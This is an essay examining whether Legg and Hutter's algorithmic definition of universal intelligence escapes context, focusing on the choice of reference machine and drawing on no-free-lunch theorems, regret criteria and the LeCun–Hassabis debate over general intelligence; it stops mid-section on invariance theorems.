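# Can intelligence be defined without a context? The role of the reference machine in algorithmic definitions

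## The universal measure of intelligence and the machine it is written for

An algorithmic definition of intelligence gives a score to anything that acts and receives feedback, including people, animals and programs. It is based on the theory of computation rather than on questions chosen by a test author. Legg and Hutter proposed the best-known definition of this kind in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They average an agent's success over every environment that a computer program could generate, giving more weight to environments with shorter programs. Program length depends on the programming language, so they had to measure it on one particular universal computer, the *reference machine*. Choosing a different machine can change the score. It is therefore unclear whether the definition removes context or only moves it into the choice of machine, where it is less visible.

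### The trouble with ordinary tests

Human intelligence tests have depended on place and language from the start. Alfred Binet's test of 1905 consisted of 30 short everyday tasks, such as counting coins and naming parts of the body, and compared each child with others of the same age. Lewis Terman of Stanford University had to revise the test for his English version because the French age norms fitted American children badly. David Wechsler later objected that Binet's tasks were too verbal, which put deaf people and non-native speakers at a disadvantage. John Raven replaced words with patterns of shapes. Legg and Hutter, who recount this history, grant that such tests are reliable and predict school results well. But they object that someone always has to decide how much each ability counts, and cultures differ on that.

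The difficulty is worse with animals, because the people who design the tests have human senses and motives. Rats learn some relationships far more easily through smell than through other senses, so a test with lights may underrate them. There is also no obvious way to check the result. School marks can validate a child's test, but if the number of offspring validated an animal's, bacteria might rank as the most intelligent life on Earth. Tests can also overrate machines, because feats of memory and arithmetic that were once hallmarks of intelligence are trivial for them. A program made up of separate routines for number series, shape patterns and verbal analogies might reach a respectable IQ and be nearly useless at anything else. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, finds that the media still apply IQ tests and college entrance exams to AI systems, and mislead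 the public by ignoring how those systems differ from people.

Suppose someone wants to rank a person, a crow and a chess program on one scale. *Context* is whatever the tester has to settle before any of them can have a score. The tester has to choose tasks, such as opening a latch or finishing a sentence, and decide how much each counts, since a crow that is good with latches and hopeless with sentences will rank high or low depending on the weights. The tester also has to set goals, because a crow may work for food where a person works for praise, and connect each candidate to the tasks through an interface, such as a keyboard, a beak or a data file. Another decision is whether using resources such as time and memory lowers the score. Algorithmic definitions also require a choice of reference machine.

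Legg and Hutter leave resources out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just for having a smaller brain. They consider efficiency desirable but distinct from intelligence. Removing context from the tasks, goals, interface and weights is harder, and much of the context they remove comes back in the choice of reference machine.

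### Agents, environments and reward

Legg and Hutter extract a common core from ten definitions, most of them by psychologists: intelligence is the ability of an agent to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this precise, they use reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward. They first illustrate it with the Two Coins Game. In each round, somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player has to guess whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show before the coins settle. The player keeps both coins if the guess is right and gets nothing otherwise. The player is the *agent*, and whatever produces, tosses and hands over the coins is the *environment*. The guess is the agent's action, the number of heads is its observation, and its reward is one dollar or nothing.

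With two fair coins, exactly one lands heads half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. The best policy is to always guess 1, which earns 50 cents a round on average, compared with about 33 for random guessing. If each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, always guessing 2 is better. An agent that keeps count and adjusts its guesses will do well with both fair and biased coins, and the measure should capture that flexibility.

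An agent, written π, is a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions and gives a probability for each possible next action. An environment, written μ, takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward. Nothing restricts how the agent works internally. It may be a program, an uncomputable function, a person pressing keys or even a huge look-up table of good answers. Legg and Hutter accept that such a table would count as intelligent if it performed well enough.

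The measure defines goals through rewards. A trainer can't explain a task to a dog in words but can give it treats, and a dog that seeks treats will learn whatever trick earns them. Similarly, specifying an environment that rewards a goal is enough to set that goal for an agent. Legg and Hutter concede that this is a simplification, since rewards don't come from the universe itself. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly.

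The interface requires a first convention. Actions and observations are symbols from finite sets, and someone has to decide which symbol stands for what. This hardly matters for coins, but for a crow somebody must turn the symbols into sights and pecks, and the rats that learn best by smell suggest that the translation affects the result. Legg and Hutter point out that an exchange of symbols is so general that it favours no particular senses or limbs. This is true of the channel but less clearly true of the coding, because relabelling the actions turns one environment into another, and the program that describes the new one may be longer or shorter.

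The agent should collect as much reward as it can, but the period over which to count that reward is a second convention. One agent might quickly settle for a reward of 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then gets 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds their totals are 90 and 36, but the explorer draws level at round 640 and stays ahead from then on. The usual remedy is a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward i rounds ahead by γ^i. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it is ten rounds ahead and 0.004 if it is a hundred rounds ahead. The agent in effect looks about 20 rounds ahead, and for any γ below 1, some task needs a longer horizon.

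Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition without a free parameter, so they dropped the discount rate and required that the total reward from any environment be at most 1. The *value* of an agent in an environment, V(π, μ), is then the total reward it can expect there, a number between 0 and 1.

The preference about time remains, but it is now built into the environments. To meet the condition, the Two Coins Game has to pay less and less as it goes on. If round k pays 2^−k dollars, always guessing 1 has a value of 1/2 with fair coins. But only about a millionth of the money is left after 20 rounds, so an agent that needs 20 rounds to notice a bias gains almost nothing from it. If round k pays 1/(k(k+1)) dollars instead, the payments again add up to 1, but nearly 5 per cent of the money is still to come after round 20. The two payment schedules define different environments, and both belong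 in the average, so how far the measure rewards patience depends on how much weight each one gets.

### Which environments, and how much each counts

Legg and Hutter want the range of environments to be as wide as possible, but the set of *all* probability rules of the right form is too wide. It is uncountable, so some of its members have no finite description and no computer could run them as a test. Most also have little structure for an agent to learn. Legg and Hutter therefore include every *computable* environment, meaning every one whose probabilities a program can calculate. These environments can still involve chance, because although no program generates a typical endless series of coin tosses, a very short one can state the odds. Legg and Hutter add that a program could simulate everything in known physics in this sense, so the definition loses little by the restriction. They expect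 that if anyone discovered an uncomputable process, a new model of computation would follow, and with it a new version of the definition.

Including every task avoids having to choose among them, but it requires unequal weights. Programs are finite strings, so the computable environments form an infinite list. If they all had the same positive weight, the total would be infinite, and if they all had zero weight, the total would be zero. The weights must therefore approach zero further down the list.

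Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor to decide which environments should weigh more heavily. The principle is that among hypotheses that fit the data, the simplest is preferable. Intelligence tests already rely on it. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10, on the hypothesis that the k-th number is 2k. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58. Test authors mark 10 as correct and 58 as wrong only because the rule that gives 10 is simpler. An agent in an unfamiliar environment faces the same problem as the person taking the test, since many environments are consistent with what it has seen and it has to bet on some of them. If simple environments weigh more in the average, an agent that bets on simplicity will on the whole do better.

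It will not do better every time. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it. After a dozen rounds any sensible player says "Yes" without thinking, but in round 13 the stranger shoots anyone who says "Yes". A player who has not spotted the pattern may survive. Legg and Hutter still want the measure to favour the sensible player, so they average over environments instead of looking at success in any single one.

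They also distinguish complexity from difficulty. An environment can have an intricate structure and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, which makes it complex but very easy. The weights are based on complexity because Occam's razor is about how simple a description of the world is, not how simple a good strategy is.

In the number series, the rule 2k is simpler than the long polynomial when both are written in ordinary algebraic notation, which examiners and test takers happen to share. A measure meant to cover crows and programs cannot rely on a shared notation, so it must state explicitly how simplicity is measured.

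### Simplicity in bits

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules and reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A *universal* Turing machine can run any other Turing machine's programs, given a suitable interpreter, so it amounts to a general programming language. Legg and Hutter use a *prefix* universal machine, on which no valid program is the beginning of a longer valid program. If the valid programs were 0, 10, 110 and 111, for example, the machine could always tell where one ends. If a program's weight halves with every bit, these four have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. On a prefix machine such a sum can never exceed 1, which keeps a weighted average over infinitely many programs finite.

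The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine output x. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because the program needs only a loop and the number one trillion, which fits in 40 bits. If a string starts 111010110000010 and continues for a trillion digits with no pattern at all, the program has to contain the string, so it is about as long as the string itself. Nearly all strings are like this second one. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have a program that saves more than ten bits.

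Measuring an environment's complexity requires a third convention, because an environment is not a string. Legg and Hutter (2007) list all the computable environments as μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, and define an environment's complexity as the complexity of its number in the list, written in binary. A different list would give the same environment a different number and possibly a different complexity. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) instead counts the bits in the shortest program that computes the environment directly. The two methods can give different values, but the difference is limited because a program that converts one kind of description into the other has a fixed length.

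Legg and Hutter defend the choice of machine in much the same way. If a second universal machine needs an interpreter of, say, 200 bits to run the first machine's programs, then no string is more than 200 bits more complex on the second machine than on the first. This extra length, the *compiler constant*, is the same for every string. Legg and Hutter conclude that K is nearly independent of the machine and that the constant will be small for reasonable machines. The 2006 version gives a shorter argument. Since complexity is the same up to a constant, they write, "we simply pick one universal Turing machine" and fix it. But whether a constant number of bits is harmless depends on how K is used, and Legg and Hutter put K in an exponent.

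### The score and its ideal agent

They give an environment the weight 2^−K(μ), so that each extra bit of program halves it. The reason they offer is that a bit has two possible states. The *universal intelligence* of an agent is the sum of its values in all computable environments, each multiplied by its weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ)

The sum includes every computable environment μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. The measure depends on the agent only through V and on the reference machine mainly through K. An environment whose K is ten bits larger than another's gets about a thousandth of the weight.

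Because expected rewards add up, the formula can also be read as the agent's score in a single average environment, which blends all the environments using the same weights. This blend is called the *universal mixture*, and in 2006 Legg and Hutter wrote Υ as the agent's value in it. The make-up of this single environment depends on the reference machine.

The measure gives most of its weight to simple environments. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which proposes a rival way of comparing agents, almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet those at or below 100 almost completely determine an agent's score. That figure is rough, because each extra bit of complexity halves the weight of a single environment but doubles the number of possible programs, so complex environments as a group lose weight much more slowly than any one of them does. The bias towards simplicity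 is still real, and it is deliberate, but it makes the score depend heavily on which environments have very short programs on the chosen machine.

No algorithm computes K in general, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter instead compare several agents to argue that Υ ranks them sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low because it exploits no regularity, however plain, in any environment. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low. It has a very high value in chess, but chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue earns little in every other environment.

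They rank a simple learner above both. It keeps a table of which action followed which observation and what reward came next. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the best record, and one time in ten it tries something at random. It would lose to Deep Blue at chess, but it learns simple regularities across a great many environments. If an environment rewards switching between two actions, the learner misses the pattern because it does not take its own previous action into account. A version that looks two steps back can learn this pattern. Neither version will climb a playground slide if climbing brings no reward now and sliding down brings one in the next round, while staying at the bottom brings a small reward immediately. A version that adds up the next two expected rewards will climb, and earns about five times as much over those two rounds. Both looking further back and planning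 further ahead raise the agent's score.

The order is plausible, but the argument for it is informal. Legg and Hutter say that the simple learner beats the random agent in *almost all* environments. In an environment designed to punish agents for repeating a successful action, for example, the random agent does better. Since neither agent is better everywhere, their order depends on how much weight such exceptions get. Legg and Hutter do not say where humans rank. A person should do well in very simple environments, but the human brain is so specialised for human senses that its universal intelligence might be lower than that of some learning algorithms.

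A random agent can score near the bottom of the scale or in the middle, depending on how the environments are weighted. Leike and Hutter, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), observe that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high, because replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns an agent that minimises reward into one that maximises it. They find it natural for random behaviour to score exactly one half. Giving each environment the same weight as its counterpart with the rewards swapped achieves this.

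*AIXI*, an agent Hutter described before there was a universal measure of intelligence, has by definition the highest Υ that any agent can have. It starts with every computable environment μ as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives each the prior probability 2^−K(μ). As observations and rewards come in, it shifts probability towards the environments that predicted them well. Before each action, it considers all possible futures, weights them by their probability, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could carry out this procedure.

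AIXI was bound to score highest on Υ, because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations. They also cite theorems that AIXI eventually performs optimally in any environment where a general agent can, which is a more substantial result than ranking first on a measure designed around it. The prior in AIXI and the weights in Υ are the same numbers, set by the same reference machine. Changing the machine changes both, so AIXI is a family of agents, each the most intelligent possible when Υ is defined with its own machine.

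### What Legg and Hutter claim for the measure

Legg and Hutter (2007) list the properties that a good measure of intelligence should have, and under the heading "Unbiased" they argue that their measure does not depend on context. They reason that every model of computation proposed so far has turned out to be equivalent in power, so computation appears to be a fundamental property rather than a product of culture. They conclude that a measure based on computation need not define intelligence relative to any culture or species.

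The equivalence they appeal to concerns what machines can compute. It supports the choice of environments well, because the set of computable environments is the same for every universal machine. But it does not extend to program length, which the weights depend on. On a machine with the rules of chess built in as a single instruction, chess would be one of the simplest environments, and Deep Blue's score would rise.

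Legg and Hutter acknowledge that their measure still depends on the choice of reference machine, writing that "we have not entirely removed the problem." Changing the machine alters the weights by no more than a constant factor, which gives "some protection", but the relative intelligence of two agents can still change. They suggest limiting the machine's own complexity, for instance by counting the states and symbols in its table of rules. For highly intelligent agents, they expect switching between simple machines to make only a minor difference. They also mention recent attempts to identify the simplest universal machines, which would make the weights unique, but report that no elegant solution has been found. But a few lines later, under "Objective", they write that universal intelligence "does not depend on any subjective criteria."

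Both statements can be true if "objective" means only what it means in their comparison of rival tests. There, an objective measure is one that, unlike the Turing test, doesn't rely on the opinions of human judges. Υ doesn't depend on anyone's opinion once the reference machine is fixed, but someone still has to choose the machine, and the formula provides no basis for choosing it.

The two versions also differ on how much the choice of reference machine matters for simple agents. In 2006 Legg and Hutter warned that for agents less complex than the reference machine, a change of machine "could be significant". The 2007 paper drops that sentence and says that the order of the simple agents, from random behaviour up to the learner that plans two steps ahead, was "not particularly sensitive to natural choices of reference machine". The earlier warning would seem to apply to these same agents.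 Neither version gives a calculation, and neither defines "natural", the word on which the 2007 claim depends. Legg was blunter by 2011. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), in which he and Joel Veness report on a practical test, calls the dependence on the reference machine perhaps the "most worrying potential problem" with the measure.

The measure is still in use. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call it the Legg-Hutter score and use it as the background scale for AI at and beyond the human level in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose fourteen authors include both Legg and Hutter. They place human-level AI and superintelligence on one continuum, with AIXI as its end point. They say they use the score to give informal notions some formal grounding, rather than literally. They introduce it as average performance over all computable tasks,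 with more weight on the simpler ones, and don't mention a reference machine there or in the glossary. They say AIXI's simplicity prior is "not an arbitrary choice" and follows from first principles. They are more explicit than the 2007 paper about time, saying that there is no unique best way to weigh near reward against distant reward in tasks without a fixed end, so someone has to choose a scheme.

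The machine does appear later, under the shortcomings of the theory. Critics may object that average performance over all computable worlds is irrelevant to systems that have to work in ours. Genewein and colleagues answer that one could exclude some worlds, which requires strong assumptions, or, less drastically, measure complexity on a different universal Turing machine. They repeat the standard defence that the choice of machine is often considered irrelevant in the limit, because an interpreter of fixed size can translate between any two machines, but they grant that in practice the issue may be more than "a theoretical nuisance". As a remedy, they suggest gathering as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor on it.

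This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the prior is not an arbitrary choice. First principles may well justify the form 2^−K, but they don't determine which machine to measure K on, and if changing the machine fits the measure to our world, the choice of machine matters. A predictor trained on data from interesting sources would also bring back much of the context that Legg and Hutter set out to remove in 2007.

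## Why every average of performance needs a weighting of tasks

An average over the infinite list of computable environments cannot count them all equally, so it needs weights, and the reference machine sets them. A tester can count every task equally in a finite set, which removes the need for a reference machine, but if the set contains every possible sequence of outcomes, all predictors get the same average score.

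### Counting every task equally

Suppose a predictor guesses the first bit of a two-bit sequence, sees the answer, and then guesses the second. The sequence can be 00, 01, 10 or 11. If all four count equally, any first guess is right for two of them. Once the first bit is known, one of the two remaining sequences ends in 0 and the other in 1, so any second guess is also right half the time. Every predictor therefore averages exactly one correct bit.

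If we now give 00 and 11 a weight of 3/8 each, and 01 and 10 a weight of 1/8 each, the first bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the second bit equals the first three times out of four. The table shows the number of correct bits for three rules that all start by guessing 0.

| Sequence | Repeat the last bit | Alternate | Always guess 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 01 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
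| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average, equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average, 00 and 11 favoured | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

If 01 and 10 had the larger weights instead, "repeat" and "alternate" would swap places.

Results of this kind are called *no-free-lunch theorems*. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a general version by counting the functions that assign one of k outputs to each of n inputs. Once a learner has seen m of the outputs, k^(n−m) functions still fit, and for any unseen input they divide equally among the k possible outputs. In one example, the inputs and outputs are the numbers from 0 to 18, and the learner has seen that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and only about 15 quintillion of them, one in 19, assign 0 to 0, as most people would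 expect.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience alone can't teach us which functions to expect, because learning from past tasks is itself a learning problem, to which the same counting argument applies. In their toy model of evolution, each creature in an infinite population is born to compute some function on the 19 numbers, and each day only those that return the day's number unchanged survive. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three numbers correctly. But if the original population contained all functions in equal proportion, only one survivor in 19 will pass a test on a new number. Real evolution could do better because simple molecular circuits were more common than complicated ones from the start.

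Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, makes a similar point about choosing methods by their track record. If one scientist tries several learning methods on data held back for testing and adopts the best performer, while another adopts the worst, the methods they choose do equally well on new cases when averaged over all possible problems with equal weights.

Wolpert, who published the first of these theorems in the 1990s, uses equal weights as a mathematical tool and does not believe that all problems are equally likely. He shows that a method's performance is the sum of its results on each problem, each multiplied by that problem's weight, as in the last two rows of the table. A method does well to the extent that it gets good results on the problems with large weights. Υ has the same form, with 2^−K as the weights.

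Wolpert proves that averaging over all possible weightings, instead of choosing one, brings the tie back. In the two-bit case, no sequence has an advantage across all weightings, so each has an average weight of 1/4.

Unequal weights don't guarantee a difference either. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint showed that all search methods tie exactly when functions with the same values in a different order have the same weight. For example, two closed boxes might each hold a 0 or a 1, with the table's weights of 3/8 for 00 and 11 and 1/8 for 01 and 10. Someone looking for a 1 has an even chance with either box, and if the first holds a 0, only the other is left to open. All search methods therefore tie under the same weights that gave the predictors different averages.

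Under *universal* weights, which halve with each extra bit of program length, some search methods do find a function's maximum faster than others on average. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) prove this in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, but they also prove that no computable method can be much faster than random search. This is partly because simple functions can be hard to search. A function that is 0 everywhere except at one point has a short program, but its zeros don't indicate where that point is.

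Supporters of universal weights have objected to the theorems' premise that all observations are equally possible. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this premise misguided, and absurd when applied to the real world. It proposes assuming only that the world has some structure, without specifying which. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) likewise replaces equal weights, under which algorithms tie, with a preference for short programs. Wolpert replies that this work assumes one particular weighting and then finds differences under it, as the theorems lead one to expect. Both sides are right. Nobody could learn anything in a world where everything that could possibly happen had equal weight, and ours is not like that, but rejecting equal weights doesn't determine what should replace them.

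### Hibbard's result for agents

The predictors and searchers above cannot affect their problem, but an agent's actions change what happens next. Hibbard (2008) proved in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that agents can also tie. His environments are *finite-state machines*. Each has a fixed number of internal states and a table that gives the next state, observation and reward for every state and action. Hibbard includes only machines that can never revisit a state, and he gives all machines with the same number of states the same weight. An agent's value in a machine is a weighted sum of its rewards over a limited number of steps, with weights that add up to 1.

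The proof pairs machines that differ in only one reward. For any state and action, one machine gives 0 for taking that action in that state, and its partner gives 1. The agent sees the same things in both machines until it takes that action in that state, so it is equally likely to do so in either one. Because the state never recurs, the agent cannot use what it learned from the reward to collect the same reward again. Across the pair, it therefore receives 0 as often as 1. The same argument applies to any two rewards and to every state and action, so all possible rewards are equally likely at each step. Every agent ends up with the plain average of the possible rewards, which is 1/2 if the rewards are 0 and 1.

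The ban on repeated states excludes the environments where trial and error works most directly. Consider a machine with a single state and two levers, each of which gives a reward of either always 1 or always 0. There are four such machines, and an agent gets two pulls. With equal weights, an agent that starts on the left and switches levers only if the first pull gives 0 averages a total reward of 1.25. One that always pulls left averages 1, and one that starts on the left and switches only after a reward averages 0.75. The scores differ despite the equal weights because each lever gives the same reward on both pulls. Agents can exploit this regularity, which here comes from the choice of machines instead of from their weights.

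Hibbard's proof also leaves out environments that involve chance and environments of unlimited size. It counts machines, not behaviours, so a behaviour produced by many different tables counts many times, whereas Υ counts it once. Hibbard says that if Υ added up programs, a reference machine could give nearly the same tie, but that the duplicates are an obstacle. His result is therefore not a theorem about Υ.

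Hibbard defends the ban on repeated states as physically realistic. By one estimate he cites, the universe contains no more than 10^90 bits, which would make it a finite-state machine, and the second law of thermodynamics prevents it from repeating a state. But the tie depends on equal weights as well as the ban, because equal weights make the reward in each new state independent of everything that came before. In the physical world, the same laws apply in new states, and Hibbard points out that people predict by recognising a new situation as similar to earlier ones. He concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past.

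### Scoring by the worst case or by regret

Perhaps we should not average performance at all. Decision theory offers ways to rank options without assigning probabilities to the possible states of the world. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes the two best-known ones. *Maximin* judges each option by its worst result in any state. *Minimax regret* compares each option with the best one available in each state and judges it by its largest shortfall.

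Regret separates the agents on the four lever machines. The agent that changes levers after an unpaid pull is never more than 1 short of the best possible total, while the agent that always pulls left is 2 short on the machine where only the right lever pays. Comparing these two agents requires no weights, since the first does at least as well on every machine. The worst case does not separate them, because one machine never pays and so every agent's worst result is 0.

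Over all computable environments, neither worst-case value nor maximum regret distinguishes between any two agents. Some environment never gives any reward, so every agent's worst-case value is 0. Every agent's regret in that environment is also 0, because no agent could do better there. But for every deterministic agent, there is an environment that gives a reward of 1 for any first action except the one that agent takes, and nothing after that. The agent's value there is 0 while some other agent's is 1, so its regret is 1, the highest possible.

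Hibbard constructs an environment in which even AIXI, Legg and Hutter's ideal agent, gets no reward at any of the first n steps, while another agent gets the full reward at each one. This is possible even though AIXI is uncomputable, because the environment only has to store a finite table of AIXI's possible behaviours over those steps, not compute all of its behaviour.

Acting at random helps only a little. If there are two possible actions, an agent that chooses its first one by tossing a coin reduces its regret to 1/2 in the environment above. But another environment may work like a combination lock, which gives a reward of 1 for one particular sequence of 20 actions and no feedback until then. There are about a million such sequences, so any agent has at least one that it produces with a probability of no more than about a millionth. In the environment that rewards that sequence, the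 agent's regret is almost 1, and longer sequences bring it as close to 1 as one likes. The upper limit of regret is therefore 1 for every agent, random or not.

These methods become useful again only if we exclude the environments that punish a particular agent. Excluding an environment means giving it zero weight, which needs a justification just as the choice of 2^−K does. Dominitz and Manski accept something close to this. They suggest that intelligence might be the ability to specify a *realistic* set of possible states, one that neither leaves out real possibilities nor includes states that credible information rules out. They admit that this moves the vagueness from "intelligence" to "realistic".

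### Occam's razor as a reason for the weights

If weights are unavoidable, Legg and Hutter need to justify theirs. Dominitz and Manski note that Υ is a standard expected value, with 2^−K serving as a subjective probability, and they reject Occam's razor as a reason for choosing that probability. They say that ideas of simplicity vary greatly from person to person, and they know of no serious basis for believing that simple environments are more likely than complex ones. There is scientific reason to think that simplicity and complexity coexist, since particles combine into planets and cells into mammals.

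In the US Current Population Survey, over 40 per cent of the answers about income are missing. The simplest hypothesis is that people who don't answer earn about the same as people who do. Suppose 40 per cent don't answer, and half of those who do earn more than some given amount. The true share of the population earning more than that amount could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent, but under the simplest hypothesis it is 50 per cent. If that hypothesis is wrong, a larger survey with the same response rate will not correct the error.

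K is exact once the reference machine is fixed, so the charge of vagueness applies to the choice of machine. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any weighting can be described as a preference for simplicity, because one can always design a code that gives the shortest names to the items with the most weight. In a code with short names for 01 and 10, alternation would count as simpler than repetition.

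The other charge, that simple environments may not be more likely, is harder to answer. Treating the weights as something other than probabilities might avoid it, since an examiner can give a question many marks without believing that it will come up in life. Occam's razor would then no longer support the weights, however, because it is a rule about what to believe. Hibbard makes a related complaint. In prediction, short programs are good answers, but in an intelligence test the programs are the questions, and longer ones pose harder questions that arguably deserve more weight. He grants that the weights must still approach zero as complexity increases, which supports Occam's razor only weakly. This limit holds on every reference machine, and it leaves the weights of any finite number of environments completely open.

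### The dispute over general intelligence

The theorems came up in a public argument about whether general intelligence exists. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that it doesn't exist, because human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis conceded that, because of no free lunch, any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that a general system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and AI foundation models are approximately Turing machines.

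In February 2026, LeCun repeated that humans are "extremely specialised" (Hindustan Times, *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*). *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, made the case more fully that month. Its main example is Magnus Carlsen. He is widely considered the best chess player ever, but he is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better. In answer to Hassabis, Goldfeder and colleagues say that humans have neither general nor universal intelligence. Even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, limits on memory, time and attention mean they can represent only "an infinitesimal fraction" of the possible functions.

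They also argue that definitions of intelligence covering everything computable are not feasible, because under the no free lunch theorem no algorithm works best for every problem. They include Legg and Hutter's definition among these, arguing that finite resources don't allow strong ability on so many tasks.

The theorem does not support that conclusion. It establishes a tie when all possible problems have equal weights, but Υ uses unequal ones. Υ also doesn't require anyone to be good at everything, since it is a scale that can extend beyond what any real system will reach.

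Goldfeder and colleagues offer a second argument, that a finite supply of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. This differs from the no-free-lunch argument, where the tie holds even for agents with unlimited energy. It also assumes that every task needs its own share, but the agent that changes levers after an unpaid pull uses one rule on all four machines. They may still be right that specialists win in practice, but their better evidence for this is empirical, such as the success of the protein-folding system AlphaFold and the finding that training on several tasks at once can make a system worse at some of them.

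Their "infinitesimal fraction" also depends on a weighting, because it measures human ability by the share of functions people can handle, which counts all functions equally. Nearly all functions have no pattern, so no agent could predict their unseen values, and few people would want one to. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that in machine learning, too, it does not matter if a learner fails on problems nobody wants to solve.

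Hassabis's argument has a gap as well. A universal machine can run any learning program, but it learns only what the program it is running can learn. For every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence whose next bit is always the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, and the predictor will never learn that sequence, no matter how much data it gets. Ebtekar and colleagues express this as infinite regret, since another predictor that is about as fast gets every bit right. So no computable learner can learn every computable sequence. Two learners that are universal in Hassabis's sense may succeed on different sequences, and comparing them again requires weights.

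In place of general intelligence, Goldfeder and colleagues propose *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to tasks outside the human domain that have utility. They measure it by how quickly the system learns new tasks. The utility condition excludes an endless supply of useless tasks, but they leave utility undefined and regard its exact definition as largely separate from their argument. Ranking systems, however, requires a definition. Suppose one system learns to fold proteins in a day and laundry in ten days, and another needs ten days for proteins and one for laundry. Which adapts faster depends on how much each task counts, so utility weights tasks here as 2^−K weights environments in Υ.

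*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) builds this dependence into its definition, under which a system is generally intelligent only relative to a set of tasks, a distribution over them, a measure of performance and a resource budget. A claim that leaves these out is undefined rather than false. Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make a system lose this status. That can happen when the status depends on a pass mark that the system only just meets. An average of values between 0 and 1 is less fragile, since moving one per cent of the weight between tasks changes it by at most 0.01, but a change of reference machine can move far more weight than that.

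## What the invariance theorems prove

The invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity implies that changing the reference machine can alter the weight of any one environment only by a limited factor. Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of program length independently of Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, hinted at the theorem in 1964. The limit is much more useful for predicting a sequence than for scoring an agent.

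### The proof for program length

Let U and V be two universal machines. Since V is universal, someone can write an interpreter for U on it. This is a program r such that V, given r followed by any program p for U, produces the output that U would produce from p. Let c be the length of r in bits. Now take any string x and its shortest program on U, which has K_U(x) bits. With r in front, it becomes a program for x on V with K_U(x) + c bits. The shortest program for x on V may be shorter than this but cannot be longer, so

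K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c.

The interpreter does not depend on x, so neither does c. An interpreter for V on U gives the same inequality in the other direction, perhaps with a different constant. If c is the larger of the two constants, the complexity of any string differs by at most c bits between the machines.

In *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, Bédard (2025) constructs a machine for which one can count these bits. It works from a numbered list of all Turing machines, and each of its programs begins with the number of the machine to imitate. To show where the number ends, the program first gives one bit for each digit, then a separator, then the digits. Imitating a machine whose number has nine binary digits therefore takes 19 extra bits, whatever the rest of the program does. By the same theorem, the shortest LISP program and the shortest Python program for a string never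 differ in length by more than some fixed amount. Bédard grants that this amount may be large, but considers it irrelevant for long enough strings.

The proof requires V to be universal, meaning that it can compute everything any other machine can, and also to accept U's programs unchanged once it has read the interpreter. Bédard mentions a universal machine that fails the second condition because it reads the program to be imitated as a row of ones, whose length encodes the program. A 20-bit program becomes a row of more than a million ones, and each further bit doubles the row, so no constant can bound the difference in length. Legg and Hutter cite the equal power of all models of computation in calling their measure unbiased, but equal power is not enough even for the invariance theorem, because machines with wasteful codes must also be excluded.

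### From lengths to weights

Universal intelligence uses 2^−K, so a difference of c bits in complexity becomes a factor of 2^c in weight:

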